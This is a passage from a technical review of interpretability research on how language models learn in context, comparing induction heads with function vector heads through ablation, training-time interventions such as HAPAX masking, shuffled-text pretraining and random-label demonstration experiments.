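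Olsson and colleagues also described a rival explanation. Early in training, a model may learn to make heads in different layers work together, which could produce induction heads and several other mechanisms at the same time. In that case the timing would be the same even if the other mechanisms produced most of the in-context learning in large models. The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still states the causal result only for the attention-only model.

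### Two measures with one name

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several worked examples of a task and the model has to answer a new case. The natural measure is accuracy. Olsson and colleagues knew of this meaning but chose a measure that did not depend on a selection of tasks. Yin and Steinhardt call it the token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

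The loss at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Olsson and colleagues found that the loss is typically about 0.4 lower at token 500 than at token 50, so the model gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5, as a geometric average).

One result in the paper already suggested that this measure was a poor substitute for few-shot accuracy. The difference was about 0.4 in both a tiny two-layer model and the model with 13 billion weights, though nobody would expect the two to learn a task from examples equally well. The large model predicted better everywhere, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, so a comparison that starts at token 50 misses most of it.

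The same subtraction can hide the effect of an ablation. In this made-up example, part X helps the model equally throughout a text, and part Y helps only later on:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| X removed | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Y removed | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

Removing X does more damage than removing Y at both positions, yet the token-loss difference suggests that only Y matters.

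### A rival mechanism

By the time Yin and Steinhardt ran their tests, researchers had proposed a second mechanism for few-shot learning. Two groups had found that some heads produce a compact code for the task in the prompt, such as "give the antonym". Adding this code, called a function vector, to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without any examples. The heads that produce these vectors are called function vector heads.

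To find them, Yin and Steinhardt used a score developed by Todd and colleagues. They averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which breaks the link between inputs and answers but keeps other clues such as the format. Finally, they replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average:

function vector score = P(right answer) with the average inserted − P(right answer) without it

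If the insertion raised the probability from 20% to 23%, for example, the score would be 0.03. As a check, they summed the average outputs of the top 2% of heads and inserted the result into the residual stream a third of the way through the network. In most models, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

They compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. In seven of the 12, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. Function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Removing many heads with high induction scores will therefore also remove some that carry information about the task.

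### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, replacing each head's output with its average over the task prompts, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random heads. They used 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples in each prompt. None of these tasks was among the 26 used to score the function vector heads, although four were variations on tasks from the same collection.

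Ordinary ablation made induction heads look important. Removing them lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, though less than removing function vector heads. This agreed with earlier work. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2025), for example, disabled induction patterns and concluded that few-shot learning depends on them. As Yin and Steinhardt removed more of the top-ranked heads of each type, the two sets overlapped more and the drops in accuracy became more similar.

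They therefore repeated the ablations with what they call exclusion. When removing heads by induction score, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function vector score and took the next one in the ranking. They did the reverse when removing heads by function vector score. A made-up model with 1,000 heads shows why this separates the explanations. Two of the 20 heads with the highest induction scores are also strong function vector heads.

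| Heads removed | Accuracy if induction does the work | Accuracy if function vectors do the work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 20 random heads | 58% | 58% |
| The 20 with the highest induction scores | 45% | 45% |
| 20 with high induction scores, sparing the two dual heads | About 45% | About 58% |

Ordinary ablation gives 45% under both explanations. Only the last row distinguishes them.

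In models with more than 1 billion weights, the results resembled the right-hand column. Removing induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70-million-weight model, however, the two kinds of head had similar effects. Replacing outputs with zeros or with another head's output led to the same conclusions.

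The comparison between induction heads and random heads is the most convincing part. Only the top 2% of heads by function vector score are spared, so some moderately strong function vector heads are still ablated along with the induction heads. This should have made induction heads look more important than they are, yet ablating them did no more harm than ablating random heads.

Comparing the two kinds of head directly is less fair, because the function vector score measures how much a head improves few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only where a head attends on random tokens. Heads chosen for their effect on few-shot answers are likely to matter more for those answers, even on new tasks. The function vector heads left intact when the induction heads were ablated also tend to have fairly high induction scores, so they may have preserved some of the model's copying ability.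 The experiment shows that large models do not need their specialised induction heads for these tasks, but an intact model may still use them to some extent.

### Opposite results on the token-loss difference

When Yin and Steinhardt measured how the same ablations affected the token-loss difference, the ranking reversed. In models with at least 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing function vector heads did, though the gap was smaller in the larger models. Induction heads do matter for the quantity that Olsson and colleagues measured, but that quantity is a poor guide to few-shot accuracy.

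Kapl, Maile and colleagues (*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, 2026) repeated the test, including the exclusion, on three new models with about 3 billion weights and found the same reversal. They also measured the damage at each position in a text. Removing the 9% of heads with the highest function vector scores hurt predictions from early on, and the damage then stayed roughly level. Removing induction heads did little harm at first and more as the text went on. This is the pattern of parts X and Y in the made-up example. In the standard model, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads even for late tokens, although induction heads had ranked higher on the token-loss difference.

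Of the other two models, one began training with four layers and grew by copying blocks of layers, and the other passed its activations through the same block twice. Both relied on induction heads more than the standard model did, for few-shot tasks as well as for late tokens. In all three models, function vector heads were still more important than induction heads for few-shot tasks. All three models had the same training data in the same order, so how much a model depends on induction heads seems to vary with its architecture as well as its size.

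Function vector heads also differ in what they do. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models examples from which to infer a rule about pairs of numbers, and looked for heads sensitive to the answers in those examples. Some heads supported the right answer and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressors raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on new prompts. In one case, removing the supporters lowered the log-probability margin of the right answer by 0.25, removing the suppressors raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. An experimenter who removed only the whole group would have concluded that it did nothing. The models were poor at these tasks, with 54.6% accuracy in that case when guessing would give about 50%, so stronger models may behave differently. A group of heads could also change roles between tasks, as one that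 suppressed right answers on one rule task supported them on antonyms.

### Copying tokens and copying concepts

Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads using random tokens, so their result mainly concerns heads that copy word for word. Olsson and colleagues had also proposed a looser kind of matching, which could explain a task like translation. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found that different heads specialise in these two kinds of copying.

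Their method uses words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which may become "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from just before a repeated word and patched it into a prompt where the word had not appeared. If this raised the probability of the word's second token, the head was probably carrying the whole word and not just the next token. Heads that did this, called "concept" heads, tended to attend to the end of a word, where models usually collect its meaning, whereas ordinary "token" induction heads attended to the next token to copy.

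Feucht and colleagues then gave Llama-2-7B lists of ten items to copy or transform, and replaced the outputs of each kind of head with averages over random documents:

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Survives |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Survives | Gets much worse |
| Copy English words | Survives | Survives |

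This is a double dissociation, so general damage or a difference in difficulty cannot easily explain it. The model can still copy English words after either removal because it can use either route. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences it was meant to copy. It kept the meaning of a sentence from Nabokov but reordered its phrases and dropped "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B, also without 32 token heads, rewrote a Python loop more compactly instead of copying it.

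Two other models behaved much like Llama-2-7B, but the results of removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B were less clear. The separation was also weaker for single-token words.

These findings support part of the broad hypothesis, since models seem to copy meanings as well as tokens. But they are evidence against the same heads copying both. The top-ranked token heads and concept heads hardly overlapped, and the two scores were uncorrelated, although a few heads seemed to copy both.

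Concept heads may also account for some of the importance of function vector heads. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept score also had by far the highest function vector score, so an ablation that spares the top function vector heads would spare it too. But Feucht and colleagues found that the two groups have different effects when they patched head outputs from one translation prompt into another with different languages and a different word. Patching concept heads changed which word the model translated but not the language of its answer, while patching function vector heads changed the language but not the word. Yin and Steinhardt did not separate concept heads from the rest, so their experiment cannot show how much each group contributes to few-shot accuracy.

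### The claim that survives

The evidence supports the claim that induction heads help models repeat earlier text and make better predictions late in a long text, which is narrower than the original claim. They account for nearly all of the token-loss difference only in small models without MLPs. They are not the main mechanism of few-shot learning in standard models with more than 1 billion weights, except perhaps on tasks that require exact copying.

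*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested copying in models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each model saw 500 random words, followed by a repeat of one from the middle of the list. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the word that had come next in the list had a probability of 4.3% with the strongest induction head removed and 1.4% with the top 100 removed. Removing 100 random heads usually raised that probability. The paper also gave Llama and Qwen models a few-shot task, in which they saw nine lists with their copies and then had to repeat a list of 14 letters. Removing induction heads harmed performance on this task more than removing random heads did. "Few-shot learning" therefore covers tasks with different mechanisms, and an average over 19 tasks can hide a task that depends on induction heads.

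Even for copying, a single induction head is often not critical. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, zeroed the strongest induction head in each of eight small models and compared the effect with zeroing the whole MLP block in the same layer. The table shows how much worse each removal made the models at copying repeated tokens. The last column shows how many standard deviations the head's effect was above the average effect of removing one of 24 random heads.

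| Model | Top induction head removed | MLP block removed | Head compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 small | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

Removing the MLP block did more harm than removing the induction head in five of the eight models, so Saldaña Ulloa does not claim that attention matters more than MLPs for copying. But in those five, removing the induction head was not clearly worse than removing a random head, perhaps because other induction heads took over. In the three models where the induction head clearly mattered, removing the MLP block did less harm or even improved copying. An MLP block is also much larger than a head, with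 24 times as many weights in GPT-2 small, so if removing either did similar damage, the MLP block would matter less per weight.

### A possible role during training

Induction heads could still matter for how models acquire few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt examined the Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and few-shot accuracy began to rise around the same time. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and accuracy continued to improve as they strengthened. Many of these heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

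Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism from which the more effective function vector mechanism develops. A head that keeps its copying ability while gaining other functions could show similar changes during training, because its attention would spread and its induction score would fall. They consider this less likely because function vector heads with low induction scores matter so much in the finished model. Some function vector heads never had high induction scores, so induction cannot be a necessary stage for every head. Ablating a finished model cannot show whether function vector heads would have formed without induction heads. Testing that requires experiments that alter training, for instance by removing the pressure to copy.

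## Keeping a capability from forming during training

Large models may need induction heads to develop few-shot learning, even if they can later do without them. Ablating the heads only after training would not reveal that early dependence.

The opposite error is also possible. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) that a network may fail to recover from losing a useless leftover of early training because parts that formed later have become entangled with it.

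Suppose a model has a mechanism A and an ability B. Two experiments together distinguish four cases:

| Role of A | A removed from the finished model | Model trained without A |
|---|---|---|
| B always works through A | B fails | B does not develop |
| A is only a stepping stone to B | B survives | B does not develop |
| B came to rely on A, but another method would do | B fails | B develops, perhaps later |
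| A has nothing to do with B | B survives | B develops |

Either experiment alone leaves two possibilities open. The last column also holds only if the experimenter can keep A from forming without changing anything else the model learns, which is difficult.

The same part of a model can have opposite effects at different points in training. *Copying Before Suppression* tested Pythia-160M on IOI, the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". After 2,000 training steps, the wrong, repeated name led by 0.753 logits. When the residual stream in three middle layers was replaced with random vectors at the second mention of that name, the right name led by 0.167. In the finished model, the right name led by 3.790, but after the same replacement the wrong name led by 0.336. Ablating only the finished model would correctly show that this information helps, but not that it did harm earlier in training.

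The heads that make up a circuit can also change after it forms. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed induction heads in three models with about a billion weights, and found that the circuit at formation overlapped the final one by only about a third. In one model, OLMoE, the two most selective early heads faded almost completely.

### Removing a mechanism from the start

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, ran both experiments on a small transformer with two layers of attention heads. The model saw two labelled images and had to label a third image of the same kind as one of them. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so the model had to use the examples. All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Removing even the strongest one from the finished network lowered accuracy by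 only about a percentage point, because the others made up for it.

Singh and colleagues then trained the network from scratch with only one second-layer head working, and repeated this for each of the eight. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full network. The network could therefore learn the task without the extra heads, but they sped up learning, an effect that was not visible in the finished network.

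They also did the reverse, supplying parts of the mechanism ready-made from the first training step to see how quickly the rest developed. Induction heads formed later when there were more kinds of image or more labels. With more kinds of image, the network took longer to learn to match the new image to an example, while with more labels it took longer to learn to copy the label.

Experimenters do not know in advance which heads in a large language model will become induction heads, so Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, first tried to suppress them as they appeared. They penalised the model for attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Attention to that position fell, but the model still learned to copy by reading the same information from a neighbouring position. They also tried resetting a head to random weights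 whenever its induction score passed 0.3. A model with 160 million weights then developed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

This resembles self-repair, except that the network can compensate throughout training. As long as copying lowers the loss, training tends to produce a mechanism for it. Şahin and colleagues therefore changed what the loss measures.

Training-time experiments also take a lot of computation. In one study, each model with a billion weights took about 576 hours of GPU time, and the comparison also requires a normally trained model. Ablating a finished model requires no training, so researchers can repeat it on many heads and random controls. Few have the computing power to repeat whole training runs that many times.

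### A loss that ignores predictable repeats

Şahin and colleagues call their method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the loss if an induction head could have predicted it. The rule is:

mask token j if, for some earlier position i, token i − 1 = token j − 1 and token i = token j

In "Mrs Dursley said that Mrs Dursley", with each word as one token, the rule masks the second "Dursley" because the pair "Mrs Dursley" has already occurred. It does not mask the second "Mrs", because the pair "that Mrs" is new. The model still reads every token, but its predictions of masked tokens don't count toward the training loss.

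Two models with a billion weights each were trained from the same random starting weights, one normally and one with HAPAX. Both were trained on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The HAPAX rule masked 13.2 billion of those tokens, or 31.7%.

To check that the capability had been removed, the researchers showed each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and tested whether it predicted the 25th. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's in relative terms. It also did worse on most tasks whose answer is in the prompt. For example, it scored 17.1% when picking the first of five listed words, which is close to guessing, while the normal model scored 95.6%. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads at some point put more than 80% of their attention on the token to copy, compared with only one head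 in the HAPAX model.

Masking nearly a third of the tokens could harm copying simply by giving the model less to learn from. As a matched control, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with the same number of masked positions in each text, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy at copying random tokens | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.7% | 2.67 |
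| Random positions masked | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The control rules out the amount of masking as the cause. The loss of copying came from which tokens HAPAX masked.

### Tasks whose answer is not in the prompt

The main test was whether the HAPAX model could still learn tasks that copying the question cannot solve, such as naming a country's capital. There were 34 such tasks, with five worked examples in each prompt. Some have only a few possible answers, though. In a sentiment task, where every review is positive or negative, the right answer will usually appear somewhere among the examples, and a model can do quite well by repeating labels. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which no example had the same answer as the question. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

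| Tasks | Normal model | HAPAX | Normal model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Grammar and word meaning (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages and answering questions (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
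| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

In the ordinary version, the normal model's small lead comes entirely from the last three tasks. Without them, the normal model would average 18.8% and HAPAX 20.4%. The normal model's success on those three tasks also depended heavily on repeated labels. Its sentiment score fell from 64.6% to 2.7% when the right answer didn't appear in the examples.

The second version has its own bias, which favours HAPAX. The right answer never appears in the examples, so a model that avoids repetition has an advantage. Training with HAPAX may well encourage this avoidance, because only tokens that do not complete a repeated pair count towards the loss. The HAPAX model's sentiment score rose from 17.4% to 36.8% when the answer was excluded, although the examples had become less informative. In the HAPAX model, six of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the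 token to copy lowered that token's score, compared with two of ten in the normal model. The seven-point lead therefore probably overstates how much better the HAPAX model is at working out the task.

The grammar and translation tasks are less affected, since their answers rarely recur and the two versions give almost the same results. The HAPAX model formed the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, against 55.3% for the normal model. Some of that lead could still come from fewer copying mistakes, but the ability did develop, which was the question being tested. More examples in the prompt improved most scores, so the model was not relying only on what it already knew.

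With the answer excluded, the two models also began to improve at about the same point in training. Function vector heads formed in the HAPAX model too, and removing them harmed these tasks more than removing the heads with the highest induction scores. At this scale, function vector heads can therefore form without the usual burst of strong induction heads. Some may still develop from induction heads during normal training, as Yin and Steinhardt's observations suggest.

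### How much copying was left

HAPAX reduced copying but did not eliminate it. The HAPAX model copied random tokens about a seventh as accurately as the normal model after 5,000 steps, and about a third as accurately by the end of training. Weak induction heads might be enough to help the other abilities develop.

Some of the remaining copying may come from nearly identical tokens, such as "National" with and without a space before it, which the rule treats as different. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a stricter version that also masks approximate repeats, which it identifies by the similarity between the tokens' vectors. It masked 52.5% of all tokens, and its copying accuracy was 89% below the normal model's. It averaged 10.9% on the 34 tasks, or 12.8% with the answer excluded, both lower than the normal model's averages. It still named 29.1% of capitals, almost as many as the normal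 model, and translated better than the normal model.

The lower averages could mean that these tasks do need some copying ability, or that the stricter rule removed too much useful text. Training a model with 52.5% of tokens masked at random could have helped decide between these explanations, but the random control matched only the original rule's masking rate.

Some induction-like attention may not depend on any training for copying. A head that records the previous token has other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word. Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a layer containing such a head into an untrained network. The highest induction score among the later, still random heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

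The HAPAX model's overall loss was much higher than the normal model's, mostly because of repeated tokens that it had no reason to predict rather than general damage. Its loss was lower than the normal model's at the positions Şahin and colleagues examined where copying could not supply the next token. The token-loss difference never made its usual sudden jump, which is further evidence that this difference mainly measures copying.

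A more serious limit is that the main results come from one random seed. Two other pairs of models, trained on different hardware, showed similar trends, as did one pair with 2.8 billion weights. In that pair, HAPAX scored 25.2% against the other model's 23.0% in the ordinary version of the tasks, and 30.3% against 18.4% with the answer excluded. The random-masking control stopped after 5,000 of the 19,900 steps, so it does not show how losing a third of the training signal affects the 34 tasks by the end of training. Both smaller models were also weak, with about 2% accuracy at translating from Polish. More demanding kinds of in-context learning might depend on copying in ways that these tasks do not.

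A more complete removal is possible in a very small model. *Patterning* (2026) could make the induction circuit form earlier, later or not at all by changing the weight given to different parts of the training text. Its aim was to control the circuit, not to find out which few-shot tasks need it.

### Adding copying instead of removing it

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, more training on copying might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by adding snippets to the training text, each consisting of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, a snippet preceded about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. As controls, they trained models with the second half of each snippet reversed, with a mixture of repeated and reversed snippets, and with no snippets. Models of the same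 size trained for the same number of steps and so used the same amount of computation.

On 14 standard benchmarks, the snippets made almost no difference. At a billion weights, for example, the best snippet model averaged 24.3% and the normal one 24.2%. On 19 short tasks like those in the function vector research, models of the two smaller sizes did about as well with snippets as without, but at a billion weights the normal model was clearly better.

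The conclusion that more induction does not bring more few-shot learning is best supported at the two smaller sizes, 130 million and 500 million weights, where the snippets did make induction heads appear in earlier layers. At a billion weights, the normal model had earlier and stronger induction heads than the model trained on forward copies, and twice as many heads with a positive induction score, so the intervention had not produced the extra induction it was meant to test.

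The snippets replaced some of the natural text in training. In the model with a billion weights, they raised perplexity on new text from 14.1 to 14.9. Any benefit from extra training on copying could have offset the harm from training on less natural text.

Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads in each layer of the finished models, and compared this with removing the same number of random heads. The table shows the relative change in the average score on the 19 short tasks:

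| Model size | Normal: induction heads | Normal: random heads | Forward copies: induction heads | Forward copies: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing the induction heads hurt the normal model more at every size. Sabry and Belz suggest that training on the snippets produced several heads that could substitute for one another, while training on natural text concentrated the function in fewer heads. That would explain how a mechanism can become more visible but less necessary. However, these figures are noisy, since one random removal improved a score by 17%.

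The ablations are weak evidence that induction heads matter for few-shot learning in general. In some of the 19 tasks, the model has to choose a word from the prompt, so copying helps. The heads also came from an ordinary induction ranking, without the step Yin and Steinhardt used to exclude strong function vector heads.

### Suppressing attention to grammar

Şahin and colleagues cite syntactic attention as a case in which one development does seem to depend on another. BERT learns heads that attend to grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues found that these heads appear abruptly during training, and that the model's judgements of difficult grammar improve soon afterwards. As with induction heads, that order could be a coincidence, and across random seeds, models with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar.

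They tested the link by adding a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum of γ over all grammatically linked pairs of words

Here γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. BLiMP tests whether a model can pick the grammatical sentence from two similar ones, so guessing would score 0.50.

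| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention lowered the grammar score from 0.74 to 0.67, so the model kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over guessing. This supports a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. They accept that the suppressed model eventually found other ways to represent some of the grammar. Encouraging syntactic attention did not improve grammar, much as extra induction did not improve few-shot learning.

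The penalty may also have done more than remove a capability that others build on, because linked words are often the most useful ones for predicting each other. The main comparisons don't include a control that penalizes attention between equally distant but unlinked words, which would show how much of the damage comes from restricting attention in general.

A model trained without syntactic attention also lacks it at test time, so this result does not show whether the model needs it during training or afterwards. Suppressing a mechanism for only part of training comes closer to separating the two. Models recovered fully from a brief suppression and even did slightly better for a while, though the advantage faded with longer training. After a long suppression, syntactic attention never made its usual jump, even once the penalty was removed.

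Chen and colleagues explain this as competition between strategies. Without syntactic attention, the model's loss dropped suddenly at around step 6,000, which suggests that it had found another strategy. Models that had adopted this strategy did not later develop normal syntactic attention. Lifting the penalty midway through that drop produced the worst results. The effect of a training-time ablation can therefore depend on when it starts and stops, as well as on what it removes.

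### Shuffled text that kept some of its order

Another way to keep a model from learning something is to remove it from the training text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation that models like BERT succeed because they learn grammar. English grammar depends heavily on word order, so they trained RoBERTa, a version of BERT, on sentences shuffled to leave no word in its original position. They then trained the model a little further on each benchmark task, using normal sentences.

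The shuffled model scored only 3.3 points lower on average than one trained on normal text. On PAWS, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences made of nearly the same words mean the same thing, it scored 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for the model trained on normal text. Sinha and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of the original training comes from learning which words occur together.

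The shuffling may have done so little harm because the tasks don't need word order, or because the model learns what it needs from the extra training on normal sentences. To test these explanations, the researchers shuffled the sentences in the extra training too. Scores hardly changed on some tasks but fell noticeably on most, including PAWS, so both explanations seem to apply.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found a third reason, which is that the shuffling had not removed all the information about order. RoBERTa learns a vector for each position in a text and adds it to the token there. These vectors are its only source of information about order. In the shuffled models, the vectors for different positions still formed a regular pattern that reflected the distance between them. Ravishankar and colleagues traced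 this to three leaks:

- Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. The pieces of a word such as "waxwing" therefore stayed together in the right order, and the model could learn that neighbouring positions belong together.
- Some neighbouring words stayed together by chance, especially in short sentences. If no word of "A B C" may keep its place, the only possible orders are "B C A" and "C A B", and each preserves one of the two original pairs.
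- Short and long sentences tend to contain different words. "Thank", for example, often occurs in short formulas. The 40th position exists only in long sentences, so a token's position still carries some information about which words are likely.

They tested the third leak with small models trained on randomly drawn words. When all the words came from one overall distribution, the position vectors showed no pattern. When short and long sentences had different distributions, a pattern returned.

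Ravishankar and colleagues also trained probes to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. The probes were right 72% of the time with the shuffled model, 80% with the normal one, and 50% (chance) with a model that had no position vectors. This is weaker evidence than the three leaks because a probe may recover the positions from the vectors the shuffled model receives with every sentence, even if the model has learned little about English word order.

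Their other objection was that the original benchmarks were too easy. They gave the same models harder tasks, including sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where the model has to work out who "he" is. The table combines results from both papers, in per cent:

| Task | Normal text | Shuffled text | Normal text, no position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 86.1 | 82.6 | 63.4 |
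| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 |
| Reading comprehension (ReCoRD) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

Guessing would score 50% on the pronoun task, so the shuffled model kept less than half of the normal model's advantage over guessing. On two other tasks from the harder set, the average drop was only 1.75 points.

Sinha and colleagues' own grammar tests already gave reason for caution. When they asked the models directly for the right verb form, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 59.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Probes trained to recover sentence structure showed a smaller loss, from 80.4% to 69.3%. One of those probes even scored higher (74.2%) on a model that had read only randomly drawn words, which suggests that the probes had learned much of the structure themselves instead of recovering it from the models.

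The benchmark results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the original one. A model can do well on many language tasks without having read normally ordered sentences in its main training, provided it sees some later. The results do not show that a model can do well without any information about word order. The model without position vectors does not resolve this question either, because it could not use word order in either stage of training.

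Even a perfect shuffle would leave some information about word order, because the words of a sentence often reveal their likely order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports that reordering shuffled inputs with a trained language model removed most or all of the damage to benchmark scores. Sinha and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a model could recover only the most likely order this way, whereas grammar depends on the actual one. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a model given those words shuffled could not tell which sentence they came from.

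*Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) later tested the shuffled models on word analogies and again found mostly small differences, some of which favoured the shuffled models. It lists three possible explanations: the tasks do not need word order, the models make little use of it, or the shuffling preserved the essential information. It presents none of them as well established.

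## Changing the prompt or the reward to test an explanation

Training on shuffled text hides information from a model while it learns. Researchers can also remove information from a finished model's prompt, or from the reward it receives in later training, without touching its internals. In the earlier phrase-completion example, a model sees "prime minister" and later has to complete "prime". If it copies the second word, deleting the first mention should lower accuracy from 90% to 25%. If it remembers the phrase from training, accuracy should stay at 90%. This deletion distinguishes between the two explanations, even for models whose weights the researcher can't inspect.

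But the edit would not show how the model copies, because a token induction head, a concept head and some unknown mechanism would all fail without the first mention. An edit can also change more than the experimenter intended. Deleting a phrase makes the text shorter, so a matched control would delete an unrelated phrase of the same length. If the text mentions "prime minister" twice, deleting one mention may have no effect even though the model copies, much as a backup head can compensate for the removal of another head.

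### Random labels in the examples

A few-shot prompt might contain 16 film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review for the model to label. One explanation of why the examples help is that they teach the model which label goes with which kind of text. Another is that they only show what the task is, and the model then relies on what it learned in training. For a made-up model with 90% accuracy, the two explanations make these predictions:

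| Labels in the examples | Learns the labels from the examples | Uses what it already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
| Random | 50% | 90% |
| All reversed | 10% | 90% |
| "Foo" for negative, "bar" for positive | 90% | 50% |

Random labels remove the information, while reversed labels replace it with its opposite. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, these are doses of 0 and −1.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested random labels on six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, using up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They tested each model with a "direct" method, which picks the most likely label for the text, and a "channel" method, which picks the label that makes the text most likely. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Even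 examples with only wrong labels were usually much better than no examples. With GPT-J, these wrong-label examples kept 97% of the benefit on multiple-choice tasks, though the model did nearly 10% worse on classification.

Min and colleagues then removed other information from the examples. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from another source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of their comparisons. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by at most 2 with the channel method. They concluded that the examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

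*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) similarly reports that shuffling the labels did not change how often audio-processing models answered in the right format. But *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) shows that rewording an example's input, without changing the task, can make the example do harm even when its label is correct.

One weakness of the original experiment is that three of the models, used with the direct method, did little better than guessing on many classification datasets. Random labels cannot make a model much worse if it has learned nothing from correct ones.

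### How the answer depends on the task and the measure

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, argued that the average had hidden large differences between datasets. They varied the percentage of correct labels in the examples and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = constant + sensitivity × percentage of correct labels

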